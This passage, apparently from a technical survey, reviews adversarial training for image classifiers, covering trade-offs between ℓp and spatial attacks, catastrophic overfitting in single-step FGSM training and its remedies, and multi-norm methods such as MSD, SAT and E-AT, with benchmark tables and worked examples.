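Tramèr and Boneh also measured the trade-off on real images. They compared specialist networks, each trained on one attack type, with joint networks trained on several types using MAX or AVG training. Without a trade-off, a joint network could match each specialist on that specialist's attack, and its union accuracy could be as high as the lowest specialist score. The "no trade-off" column below lists this score.

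| Dataset and attacks | No trade-off | MAX training | AVG training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ and rotations or shifts | 71.0% | 65.7% | 65.2% |
| MNIST: ℓ∞ and rotations or shifts | 91.4% | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| MNIST: ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 71.8% | 52.4% | 49.9% |

In the first three rows, joint training falls short by about 5 to 9 points, but it's still much better than relying on a specialist. The CIFAR-10 network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks had a union accuracy of 16.4% against ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and the ℓ1 specialist had 53.1%. The CIFAR-10 budgets were fairly mild, at 4/255 for ℓ∞ (half the usual radius) and about 7.8 for ℓ1 (about two-thirds).

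The last row is much worse, partly because of gradient masking, where a network's gradients mislead the attack. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black. The network trained on ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.3 learned first-layer filters that output zero until a pixel's value passes a threshold of about 0.3. These filters work well against ℓ∞ noise, which can't push a black pixel past the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can, but the filter's gradient is zero below the threshold, so a gradient-based attack can't use it to find which pixels to change.

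This ℓ∞-trained network appeared to be 78.1% accurate under ℓ2 PGD, but its accuracy was 14.0% under an ℓ2 attack that uses no gradients. The ℓ2-trained network was 74.7% accurate under PGD and 81.7% under the gradient-free attack.

The jointly trained networks learned the same thresholds, which lowered the training loss without making the networks properly robust. Gradient-free attacks cut their union accuracy to about half. The last row therefore reflects weak training attacks as well as any real conflict between the norms.

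Two other details suggest that the CIFAR-10 shortfall isn't a fixed limit. The jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images but did worse on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised the training images because they couldn't learn features that resist both attacks.

Rotations and shifts leave black pixels at the edge of a CIFAR-10 image, so a simple program could detect them and send those images to the rotation specialist and the rest to the ℓ∞ specialist. This combined system would have an average accuracy of about 77%, compared with 73.0% for AVG training. It might not improve union accuracy, but it shows that joint training did not reach an available solution with higher average accuracy.

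### How far does protection carry over?

If training on one attack also protected against others, a defender could train on a few attacks and resist many. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested this on full-size images from 100 ImageNet classes. They used 32 attacks, consisting of six or seven strengths of each of five types: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, elastic warping, and changes to the coefficients used in JPEG compression. They trained ResNet-50 networks against these attacks and tested each network against all 32.

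At high strengths, elastic training generally improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks but reduced it against every other type. ℓ2 training transferred better to other attack types. Compared with ℓ∞ training, it gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks but higher accuracy against the other four types. This is some evidence that ℓ2 is the better choice for a defender who can train against only one type of attack.

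Kang and colleagues used a range of attack strengths because testing at only one can be misleading. If the chosen ℓ1 attack is much stronger than the chosen ℓ∞ attack, the results will look like a failure to transfer. They recommend starting with changes so small that training against them barely affects clean accuracy, and ending with changes large enough to cause serious damage.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that, even within one attack type, robustness learned at one attack strength generalises poorly to others. Training on stronger attacks reduced both accuracy on clean images and robustness to weak attacks, while training on weaker ones left the model vulnerable to strong attacks.

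Poor transfer doesn't always mean that two defenses conflict, though. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), networks tuned on either blurred or noisy images became better at classifying images with that corruption, and neither better nor worse with the other. These corruptions were random, so an attacker might still expose a conflict.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison. It tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks. For each attack, it divided the model's accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained on exactly that attack, then multiplied by 100. A model with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the ResNet-18 has 60%.

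The best average score was 67.76, from a model trained on all three norms with extra data. The best worst-case score was 3.30, so every model was almost useless against at least one attack. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest. No model scored above 38.48 on elastic attacks or 50.35 on StAdv, the smooth warping attack.

None of the models was trained on all the attacks, and the top model was trained on about 9% of them. The benchmark therefore measures how well current defences generalise, and a model trained on all the attacks might do much better.

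*Auto-ART* (2026) found smaller but substantial gaps among ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Their average accuracy across several norms was 12.3 points below their ℓ∞ accuracy, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below it. The ℓ∞-trained models were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

### Do larger models and more data narrow the gap?

On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues found that ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher across attack types than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which may overfit to the attacks used in training. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same.

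*Generalist++* (Wang et al., 2025) shows a similar pattern. With ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training, moving from a ResNet-18 to a larger WideResNet raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 44.4% to 46.1%. Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, which neither network had trained on, fell from 57.0% to 54.0%.

Architecture can matter more than size. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained networks only on ℓ∞ attacks and tested them on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. In one experiment, they changed the first layers of ConvNeXt-T, a small convolutional network. The original cuts the image into separate 4×4 patches, while the new version uses two overlapping convolutions that add very little computation. When they trained from scratch, the change raised ℓ∞ accuracy only from 37.1% to 37.6%, but it raised ℓ2 accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2% and ℓ1 accuracy from 8.8% to 18.6%.

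The same change removed a trade-off. Singh and colleagues then took networks already trained on clean images and added heavy augmentation, which randomly distorts, blends and erases parts of the training images.

| First layers | Augmentation | ℓ∞ accuracy | ℓ2 accuracy | ℓ1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate patches | Basic | 41.6% | 42.4% | 18.9% |
| Separate patches | Heavy | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
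| Overlapping convolutions | Basic | 42.2% | 42.4% | 19.7% |
| Overlapping convolutions | Heavy | 47.5% | 47.8% | 24.6% |

Augmentation improved accuracy under all three norms when the network used overlapping convolutions, but with separate patches it improved ℓ∞ accuracy and reduced accuracy under the other two. At least some trade-offs between norms therefore depend on the network's design.

At a much larger scale, AdvXL improved accuracy under all three norms, although it trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. The billion-parameter network that Wang and colleagues trained with it beat their smaller one by 1.2 points under ℓ∞, 0.6 under ℓ2 and 0.7 under ℓ1. But the gap between the best ℓ∞ and ℓ1 accuracies among ℓ∞-trained models hardly changed, going from about 26 points before AdvXL to about 24 after it.

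More data also seems to help when a network trains on several norms together. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes joint training on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was lower than with a single norm, but more training images reduced both clean and robust error. Testing whether enough data and a large enough network would close the gap on ImageNet would require repeating a run like AdvXL's with several attack types.

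## Can the training attack itself be made cheaper?

Most of the passes in adversarial training come from the steps of the attack. With a single-step attack, training on one attack type takes 4 passes per batch instead of 22, and MAX training on twelve types takes 26 instead of 242. The latter reduction would shorten the seven-month run in the earlier table to about three weeks. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), the best single-step methods roughly matched multi-step PGD training on small images in about 40% of the time. However, a model trained with single-step attacks can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness partway through a run, and most research on single-step training tries to prevent this.

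### Taking fewer steps

PGD training uses only the input gradient while it builds the attack and only the weight gradients when it updates the network. The free adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues (2019) uses both gradients from the same pass:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the perturbed batch.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradients and the perturbation with the input gradient.
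3. Repeat on the same batch m times, then move to the next batch.

The network trains on each batch of images m times in a row, for 1/m as many epochs, so the total number of passes stays about the same as in ordinary training. One drawback is this repetition of the same images. Another is that each perturbation is slightly out of date, because the weights change at the same time as the perturbation.

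Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to FGSM and added a random start. For each image, their method draws a random change η, with every number between −ε and ε, and takes one step of size α from there:

δ = clip(η + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + η, y)), −ε, ε)

Clipping is the same projection as in PGD. In the earlier two-pixel example, plain FGSM reached a loss of only 0.53. Suppose the random start is (0.55, 0.46) and α is 0.10. Both gradients are positive there, so stepping and clipping give (0.60, 0.50), where the loss is 0.67, the highest in the square. From a start with the first pixel below 0.53, the attack would still push the second pixel the wrong way. A random start therefore varies the points on which the network trains, but it doesn't make each attack reliable.

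### Training on fewer images

A different saving comes from attacking only some of the images. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, select a coreset, a small weighted subset that stands in for the whole training set. They choose the subset S and the weights γ to make this difference as small as possible:

‖ Σ over all images of gᵢ − Σ over j in S of γⱼ gⱼ ‖

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on image i after an attack, with respect to the network's parameters. For example, if two images have the gradient (2, 0) and two others have (0, 1), one image from each pair with a weight of 2 gives exactly the same total gradient as all four images.

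Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so the method uses a greedy search. It also selects whole batches instead of single images and computes gradients only for the last layer. Training starts on all the data. After that, the method attacks the full training set every few epochs to select a new subset, and trains only on that subset until the next selection.

The table gives the results for GradMatch, one of the two search algorithms Dolatabadi and colleagues tried. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The perceptual attack limits changes to an image with a learned measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. The robust accuracy reported for it is an average over five attacks the network hadn't trained on.

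| Training attack | Dataset | Images kept | Minutes, full → subset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ PGD | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 293 → 148 | 83.1% → 80.7% | 41.4% → 45.2% |
| ℓ2 PGD | SVHN | 30% | 389 → 126 | 95.3% → 95.6% | 53.0% → 50.4% |
| Perceptual | 12 ImageNet classes | 50% | 5,613 → 2,866 | 91.2% → 87.1% | 53.2% → 53.2% |
| Random-start FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 31 → 16 | 86.2% → 82.5% | 47.5% → 47.9% |

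Selection works with any attack, including a single-step one, so the two savings multiply. It also reduces the passes needed for weight updates, which a faster attack can't do. These updates take two of the four passes in single-step training, so even an attack that required no computation would only halve the time.

The loss is mostly in clean accuracy, which fell by 2 to 4 points in three of the four rows. Robust accuracy surprisingly rose for ℓ∞ PGD, which may mean that the full run had overfitted. Dolatabadi and colleagues mostly tested with attacks similar to those used in training, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

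### How single-step training collapses

Catastrophic overfitting starts with a loophole in single-step training. The network can lower its training loss by becoming robust throughout the ball, but it can also do so by classifying correctly only at the distance where the single step lands. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, followed the loss surface around images during FGSM training and describe the collapse roughly as follows:

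1. Early on, the loss rises almost in a straight line along the attack direction. FGSM finds strong examples, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD is similar.
2. The surface starts to bend. The loss now peaks partway along the step and falls again before the end.
3. FGSM jumps over the peak and lands where the network is already correct. The training examples are no longer adversarial, so the network is in effect training on harmless images.
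4. The peak grows until images there are misclassified. PGD takes shorter steps and finds it, so accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero.

In one of their collapsed networks, trained at a radius of 8/255, an FGSM step of 6/255 barely reduced accuracy, while a step of 2/255 reduced it sharply. The smaller step worked better because it stopped near the peak of the loss.

The usual training statistics don't reveal catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. In a second run with more frequent checkpoints, the drop took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

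Pan also measured the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. It fell from 0.82 to 0.00 between the same two checkpoints. A weak PGD attack can fail to reveal the collapse. Under three steps of 2/255, accuracy appeared to rise to 86%.

In Pan's runs, the cosine declined for 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell, which gives a short warning. Teymourian and colleagues found a similar signal, PertAlign, which is the cosine between the input gradients before and after the attack step. It needs no extra pass because the second gradient comes from the backward pass that updates the weights. In one run, PertAlign began to drop about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged.

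### Preventing the collapse

A random start helps but isn't reliable, especially with large networks or radii. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three random-start runs collapsed on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255. The final network scored 80.8% on clean images, 76.6% under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

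N-FGSM draws the starting noise from a range wider than ε and doesn't clip the result, so the training images vary more and some lie outside the ε-ball. This takes no extra passes through the network.

In *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) prevented the collapse even when each image kept the same noise pattern throughout training. Setting a random 30% of the pixels to zero before computing the gradient also worked. Computing the gradient at a point other than the clean image seems to be what prevents the collapse, whether or not that point changes from epoch to epoch.

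**Aligned gradients.** GradAlign adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · E[1 − cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))]

η is random noise inside the ball and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss surface is flat or evenly sloped, the two gradients point the same way and the penalty is zero. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is (1.0, −0.3) at the original image and (0.4, 0.3) after the first PGD step. Their cosine is 0.59, so the penalty before scaling is 0.41.

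GradAlign directly addresses the bending of the loss surface, but computing and comparing the extra gradients takes a lot of computation. In Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-10, it almost tripled the training time of random-start FGSM. It also doesn't guarantee robustness, since all three GradAlign runs that Zhao and colleagues report at 16/255 ended at 0% accuracy under PGD. A later section covers some related penalties that use no attack.

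FGSM-PGI starts each attack from the perturbation it found for the same image in earlier epochs, so one step can build on previous ones. But it needs more memory, using 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet compared with 4.6 GB for plain FGSM. On ImageNet, storing one 32-bit number for every pixel value of every 224×224 training image would take about 770 GB. FGSM-UAP avoids this by keeping a small set of perturbations that all images share.

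**Weight averaging.** The training program keeps a second copy of the weights and updates it after every batch:

average ← 0.9995 × average + 0.0005 × current weights

The averaged copy of the weights mostly reflects the last 2,000 or so updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10. Averaging requires no extra passes through the network, and it also helps multi-step training. In Pan and Yao's tests, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack after PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5%, while training took 1% longer.

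**Changes to the network.** Li and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer with plain FGSM, and training didn't collapse even at 16/255. They then gave a convolutional network two of the transformer's features, each of which was enough to stabilise training. One was moving the first layer's filters two pixels at a time instead of one, and the other was replacing ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth activation function. The resulting networks scored 44.4% and 43.0% respectively under AutoAttack, compared with 48.2% for ten-step PGD training.

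The first change may involve a trade-off. It makes neighbouring filter positions overlap less, but Singh and colleagues found that more overlap in the first layers improved robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. They used multi-step training on ImageNet, so it isn't clear whether the two results conflict.

### Twenty methods under the same conditions

These methods are hard to compare from their original papers, which use different networks, schedules and data. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty of them in one program. They used each method to train the same type of network for 100 epochs at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with no extra data and with three random seeds. The fast methods all used weight averaging, so the fair baseline for them is PGD with weight averaging.

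| Training method | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, seconds | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaging | 50.5% | 7,027 | 19.8% | 28,573 |
| PGD without averaging | 44.3% | 6,954 | 17.0% | 28,575 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 2,605 | 19.9% | 11,463 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 2,647 | 19.6% | 11,200 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 5,612 | 17.9% | 35,944 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 1,941 | 18.8% | 8,163 |
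| Free training | 44.3% | 1,979 | 13.5% | 8,293 |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.1% | 1,902 | 16.3% | 8,129 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 1,996 | 14.9% | 8,109 |

LIET, which removes label information from the training attack's starting point, comes within half a point of PGD on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet they differ by no more than the variation between seeds. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful, but FGSM-PGI comes from another group and does almost as well. N-FGSM is the better choice if time is very short, because it takes less than 30% of the time PGD does and scores only 1 to 3 points lower. GradAlign is hard to justify on Tiny-ImageNet, where it was slower and less robust than PGD.

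Individual results can differ widely from these averages by chance. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 5.3 points for random-start FGSM and 25.3 points for ELLE, another penalty method. A method that works well on one dataset also may not work well on another. NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100 and 10.2% on Tiny-ImageNet.

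The benchmark also makes collapses look less serious than they are, because it keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on a small validation set. Plain FGSM collapsed around epoch 20 in Pan's runs with the same setup, so its 37.3% probably comes from a checkpoint saved before most of the training. Anyone using a single-step method can run the same check, since attacking 1,000 validation images once per epoch takes little compute compared with training on 49,000. But this only keeps an early version of the network and doesn't recover the robustness that a full run would have gained.

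### Why does the network leave a robust solution?

The bending of the loss surface describes the collapse but doesn't explain why training fails to prevent it. Pan argues that this is because the training loss barely changes. At 12 points around a collapse, Pan moved gradually from the averaged weights to the current weights, recomputing the training attack at each position. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path, even though the same move destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness after the collapse. Training therefore does almost nothing to bring the weights back, and random variation between batches can move them away.

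This also explains why averaging the weights helps, since random movements partly cancel out. Pan's averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD while the current weights collapsed. But in four of the 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed in the benchmark, the averaged network collapsed too, 6 to 24 epochs later.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a network during training and that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called a trigger. In their account, FGSM's perturbations contain a weak pattern that reveals the correct class, and the network develops a separate pathway that responds to this pattern instead of the picture.

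To test this, they added a term that discourages perturbations from resembling their class average. With random-start FGSM at 16/255, the final network kept 34.0% accuracy under PGD instead of 0%. They also found that collapsed networks have a few unusually large weights, and a penalty on these outliers raised the figure to 36.2%. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch could restore stable training, but the collapse tended to return.

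These results are consistent with the backdoor explanation but do not prove it. Many unrelated changes prevent the collapse, including noise, masking and a different activation function, so a fix that works is weak evidence for the theory that inspired it.

In a second paper, *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues examined which images cause the collapse. They split each batch into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct class and doubled the radius to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training collapsed when they did this to the least confident group, but not the most confident one. Most images in the least confident group were already misclassified, so the perturbation may have been easier for the network to learn than the object. Pan similarly found that images with the smallest margin between the correct class and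 its nearest rival lost their robustness first, and largely in the same order when Pan repeated the training.

In all these explanations, the single-step attack becomes predictable, and the network handles it without becoming robust to anything else. They differ on what drives the change. If the perturbation reveals the correct label, using it should lower the training loss, but Pan found that the collapsed weights had no better training loss. The experiments used different radii and loss functions, so both could be right in their own setting. Pan also concedes that the weights drift in a consistent direction in plain FGSM training, so something like the backdoor pathway could still be causing the drift.

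### What the newer remedies add

**Resetting the weights.** Pan's remedy, which follows from the drift explanation, is to replace the current weights with their average and continue training whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best. Pan combined this with a single-step method that penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, but none of the four runs with it did, and those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. A run took about 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest methods with fewer passes and about 2 for PGD.

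The final score is sensitive to the timing of the reset. On one seed, a threshold of 8 points led to a final score of 50.6%. A threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average had already started to deteriorate, and the run ended at 7.9%. The method also scored 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, slightly above PGD with averaging, but the reset never triggered there, so that result is due to the penalties. Four runs did not collapse, but Pan calculates that this is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

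**Changing the step size.** SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, takes shorter steps when the loss surface bends. It calculates the maximum step as

α* = α₀ / (1 − r), up to a limit of 2ε

where r compares the input gradient after the step with the gradient before it. On an evenly sloped surface r is 1 and the step is as long as allowed. With their setting of α₀ = 0.02, the maximum falls to about 10/255 at r = 0.5 and 5/255 at r = 0. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between zero and this maximum. SORA uses a running average of r from earlier batches, so it needs no extra passes.

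On CIFAR-10, SORA's adaptive step stayed at its limit almost throughout, which suggests that adapting it does little there. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, where removing it cut SORA's accuracy under PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Under AutoAttack on the same dataset, SORA kept 35.5% accuracy, while N-FGSM kept 1.9%. Stability on CIFAR-10 is therefore poor evidence that a method will be stable on an unfamiliar dataset.

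**Bounding the loss.** You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and replace the loss on the attacked image. Let z be the logits for the clean image, z′ the logits for the attacked one, p the clean probabilities and y the correct label written as a list with a single 1. Then

L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z) · (p − y) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

The bound holds because cross-entropy curves upwards as the logits change, but its curvature never exceeds a known limit. Minimising the right-hand side trains the network to classify clean images correctly and to keep its logits stable under attack. Suppose there are two classes, the first is correct, and the attack changes the logits from (2, 0) to (0, 0). The true loss is then 0.69, while the bound is 0.13 + 0.24 + 1.00 = 1.37. The bound can be well above the true loss, which may be why training with it often lowers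 clean accuracy.

Adding the method to N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy from 45.2% to 47.0% under AutoAttack and from 48.3% to 49.9% under ten-step PGD, while training time rose from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. It made almost no difference to FGSM-PGI or FGSM-UAP, and it lowered the accuracy of random-start FGSM from 43.3% to 38.5%. The last result reflects a limit of the method. Its bound covers only the perturbation that the attack found, so it can't make up for an attack that misses more harmful ones.

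The second paper by Zhao and colleagues varies the perturbation radius by image, using up to 12/255 for images classified with high confidence and as little as 4/255 for those classified with low confidence. It also adjusts the labels of misclassified images. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under ten-step PGD to 60.4%, four points above the next best method. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, accuracy was 48.1%, no better than that of existing single-step methods.

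SORA, GradAlign and You and Lee's bound all favour a loss surface on which a single attack step is informative. Pan's reset instead allows the surface to bend and is meant to respond in time. The approaches could be combined, for example by using PertAlign to trigger a reset before the average deteriorates.

### Does it work on ImageNet?

Pan and Yao's benchmark stops at Tiny-ImageNet. SORA's tests go a little further, to 100 ImageNet classes. At a radius of 8/255, SORA's accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.6%, compared with 15.5% for N-FGSM and 0% for plain FGSM. Its clean accuracy was also 7.9 points higher than N-FGSM's.

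In older work on the full dataset, Wong and colleagues reported 43% accuracy under PGD at a radius of 2/255 after 12 hours of single-step training, while free training took about 50 hours to reach the same level. Part of the speedup came from low-precision arithmetic and a faster learning-rate schedule, which would speed up PGD training too. The radius was also half the now customary 4/255, and single-step training is more likely to collapse at larger radii.

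AdvXL used a two-step attack for most of its training, which is more recent evidence that an ImageNet model doesn't need a strong attack throughout. Two steps take 6 passes per batch instead of the 4 for a single step, a modest increase if it prevents a run that takes days from failing.

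## Can a few training attacks stand in for many?

For the three ℓp norms, a few training attacks can largely stand in for the full set. On CIFAR-10, switching between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks gives nearly the same union accuracy as running all three attacks on every batch, in about a third of the time. If a network already resists attacks in one norm, a few more epochs of training can extend its protection to the others.

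### Trying three directions at each step

MAX training runs each attack separately from start to finish, so the ℓ∞ attack can't build on anything the ℓ1 attack has found. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged the three into a single attack called multi steepest descent, or MSD. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
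2. Take an ℓ∞ step, an ℓ2 step and an ℓ1 step from that image, and project each result onto its own ball.
3. Run the network on the three candidates and keep the one with the highest loss.

The next step starts from the point reached by whichever step raised the loss most, and it may use a different norm. Suppose an image has two pixels and the step sizes are 0.2 for ℓ∞, 0.25 for ℓ2 and 0.3 for ℓ1. If the gradient is (3, 1), the three steps raise the loss by about 0.80, 0.79 and 0.90, so the attack takes the ℓ1 step, which changes only the first pixel. If the gradient is (2, 2), they raise it by about 0.80, 0.71 and 0.60, so the attack takes the ℓ∞ step, which changes both pixels equally.

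An MSD step takes three forward passes and one backward pass, twice as many passes as an ordinary PGD step. Ten steps and a weight update take about 42 passes, compared with 62 for MAX training. The number of passes still grows with the number of attacks, and would be about 132 with twelve attacks.

Maini and colleagues reported 47.0% union accuracy for MSD on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6% for simpler ways of combining the attacks, and 58.4% compared with 42.1% on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 advantage disappeared when Croce and Hein (2022) retrained the methods themselves, with MSD reaching 43.9% and MAX 44.0%. The main reason to prefer MSD to MAX is therefore that it takes less compute.

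### Drawing one attack per batch

Stochastic adversarial training (SAT) picks one attack at random for each batch, so training with ten-step attacks takes 22 passes per batch regardless of how many attacks are on the list. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) introduced SAT in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* and found that it made multi-attack training about four times as fast on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

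Averaged over many batches, SAT minimises the same loss as AVG training, so it should share AVG's weakness on union accuracy. In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 runs from scratch, SAT reached 40.4% and AVG 40.1%, both about four points below MAX. With twelve attacks, SAT would also use each one in only a twelfth of the batches, which could cause another problem that these experiments don't test.

Madaan and colleagues use SAT as part of a larger method. They add a small network that generates noise for each image, and train it so that learning from the noisy images lowers the classifier's loss under attack. They also add a penalty that keeps the classifier's predictions similar for the clean, attacked and noisy versions of an image. They tested the method on images no larger than those in Tiny-ImageNet.

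### Why ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks can cover ℓ2

Croce and Hein's extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT) leaves out the ℓ2 attack and runs either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack on each batch. The method relies on a geometric property of linear classifiers.

Blending two perturbations never moves a linear classifier's score further than the stronger one does alone. A linear classifier that resists every perturbation in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls therefore also resists every blend of them. These blends form the convex hull of the two balls, which contains a larger ℓ2 ball than the two balls themselves do.

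With two pixels, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 is a square with a corner at (0.2, 0.2), and an ℓ1 ball of radius 0.3 is a diamond with a corner at (0.3, 0). Their edges cross at (0.2, 0.1), which is 0.224 from the centre, so an ℓ2 ball with a larger radius would extend beyond the combined shape. The convex hull fills in this notch with a straight line from (0.3, 0) to (0.2, 0.2). The nearest point on that line is 0.268 from the centre, so the classifier also resists every ℓ2 change up to 0.268. This is why the ℓ2 step of 0.25 was never chosen in the MSD example.

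For an image with d input numbers, the largest ℓ2 radius that fits inside the union of the balls is

ε₂ = √(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1))

and the largest that fits inside their convex hull is

ε₂ = ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − α + α²)

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. On CIFAR-10, ε₁/ε∞ is 12 ÷ (8/255) = 382.5, so α is 0.5. The hull radius is then 12/√382.25, or 0.614. (Croce and Hein print 0.6178, which is slightly too high.)

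| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius inside the union | ℓ2 radius inside the hull | ℓ2 radius to defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 12 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 255 | 0.66 | 2.0 | 2 |

At these sizes, the hull radius is almost exactly √(ε₁ × ε∞), so it is easy to check whether training on two attacks should be enough. There is some margin on CIFAR-10 but none on ImageNet.

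### Does this hold for deep networks?

For a deep network, the hull radius is only a rule of thumb. A network with ReLU activations is piecewise linear, so the argument is exact only while every perturbation stays within one linear region, and an attack can cross many. Tramèr and Boneh built a classifier that resists ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks separately but not a blend of them, which shows how the argument can fail.

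Even so, experiments on CIFAR-10 support the rule. Croce and Hein trained a ResNet-18 with several pairs of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii, chosen so that the hull radius stayed at about 0.62 while the union radius ranged from 0.13 to 0.44. Robustness to ℓ2 attacks was similar for every pair, whereas it should have varied much more if only the union mattered.

They also recorded which attack produced the highest loss during MAX and MSD training. It was most often the ℓ∞ attack, three to four times less often the ℓ1 attack, and almost never the ℓ2 attack. The third of MAX training's attack computation spent on ℓ2 was close to useless.

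The rule also shows when two attacks are not enough. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) raised the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 radius to 1.5, so that the ℓ2 ball extended well beyond the hull. E-AT then kept 41.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but only 25.5% under ℓ2, and its union accuracy was also 25.5%. Croce and Hein recommend leaving out ℓ2 attacks only when the ℓ2 ball fits inside the hull, so this result isn't a fair criticism of E-AT, but anyone who changes the radii should redo the calculation.

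### Three epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10

For training from scratch, E-AT can simply alternate between its two attacks. Croce and Hein use a more careful rule for fine-tuning, when the network may already resist one of them. The probability of choosing the ℓ1 attack is

error under ℓ1 / (error under ℓ1 + error under ℓ∞)

The training program estimates both errors from batches it has already attacked, so the rule requires no extra passes. If a network misclassifies 90% of images under ℓ1 attacks and 50% under ℓ∞ attacks, 64% of the next batches get the ℓ1 attack. As the two errors get closer, this share moves towards half.

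In practice, the rule makes little difference. Compared with choosing the two attacks equally often, it left union accuracy unchanged at 42.2% for a network initially robust to ℓ∞ attacks, and raised it by 0.5 to 0.7 points for networks initially robust to ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks.

The table compares the methods on a ResNet-18. Croce and Hein fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained network for three epochs, starting from 83.7% clean accuracy and 7.7% union accuracy. The times are for one V100 GPU.

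| Method | Passes per batch | Seconds per epoch | Clean accuracy after fine-tuning | Union accuracy after fine-tuning | Union accuracy from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT | 22 | 160 | 82.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |
| SAT | 22 | 161 | 83.5% | 41.0% | 40.4% |
| MSD | 42 | 306 | 82.2% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| MAX | 62 | 466 | 82.2% | 42.2% | 44.0% |
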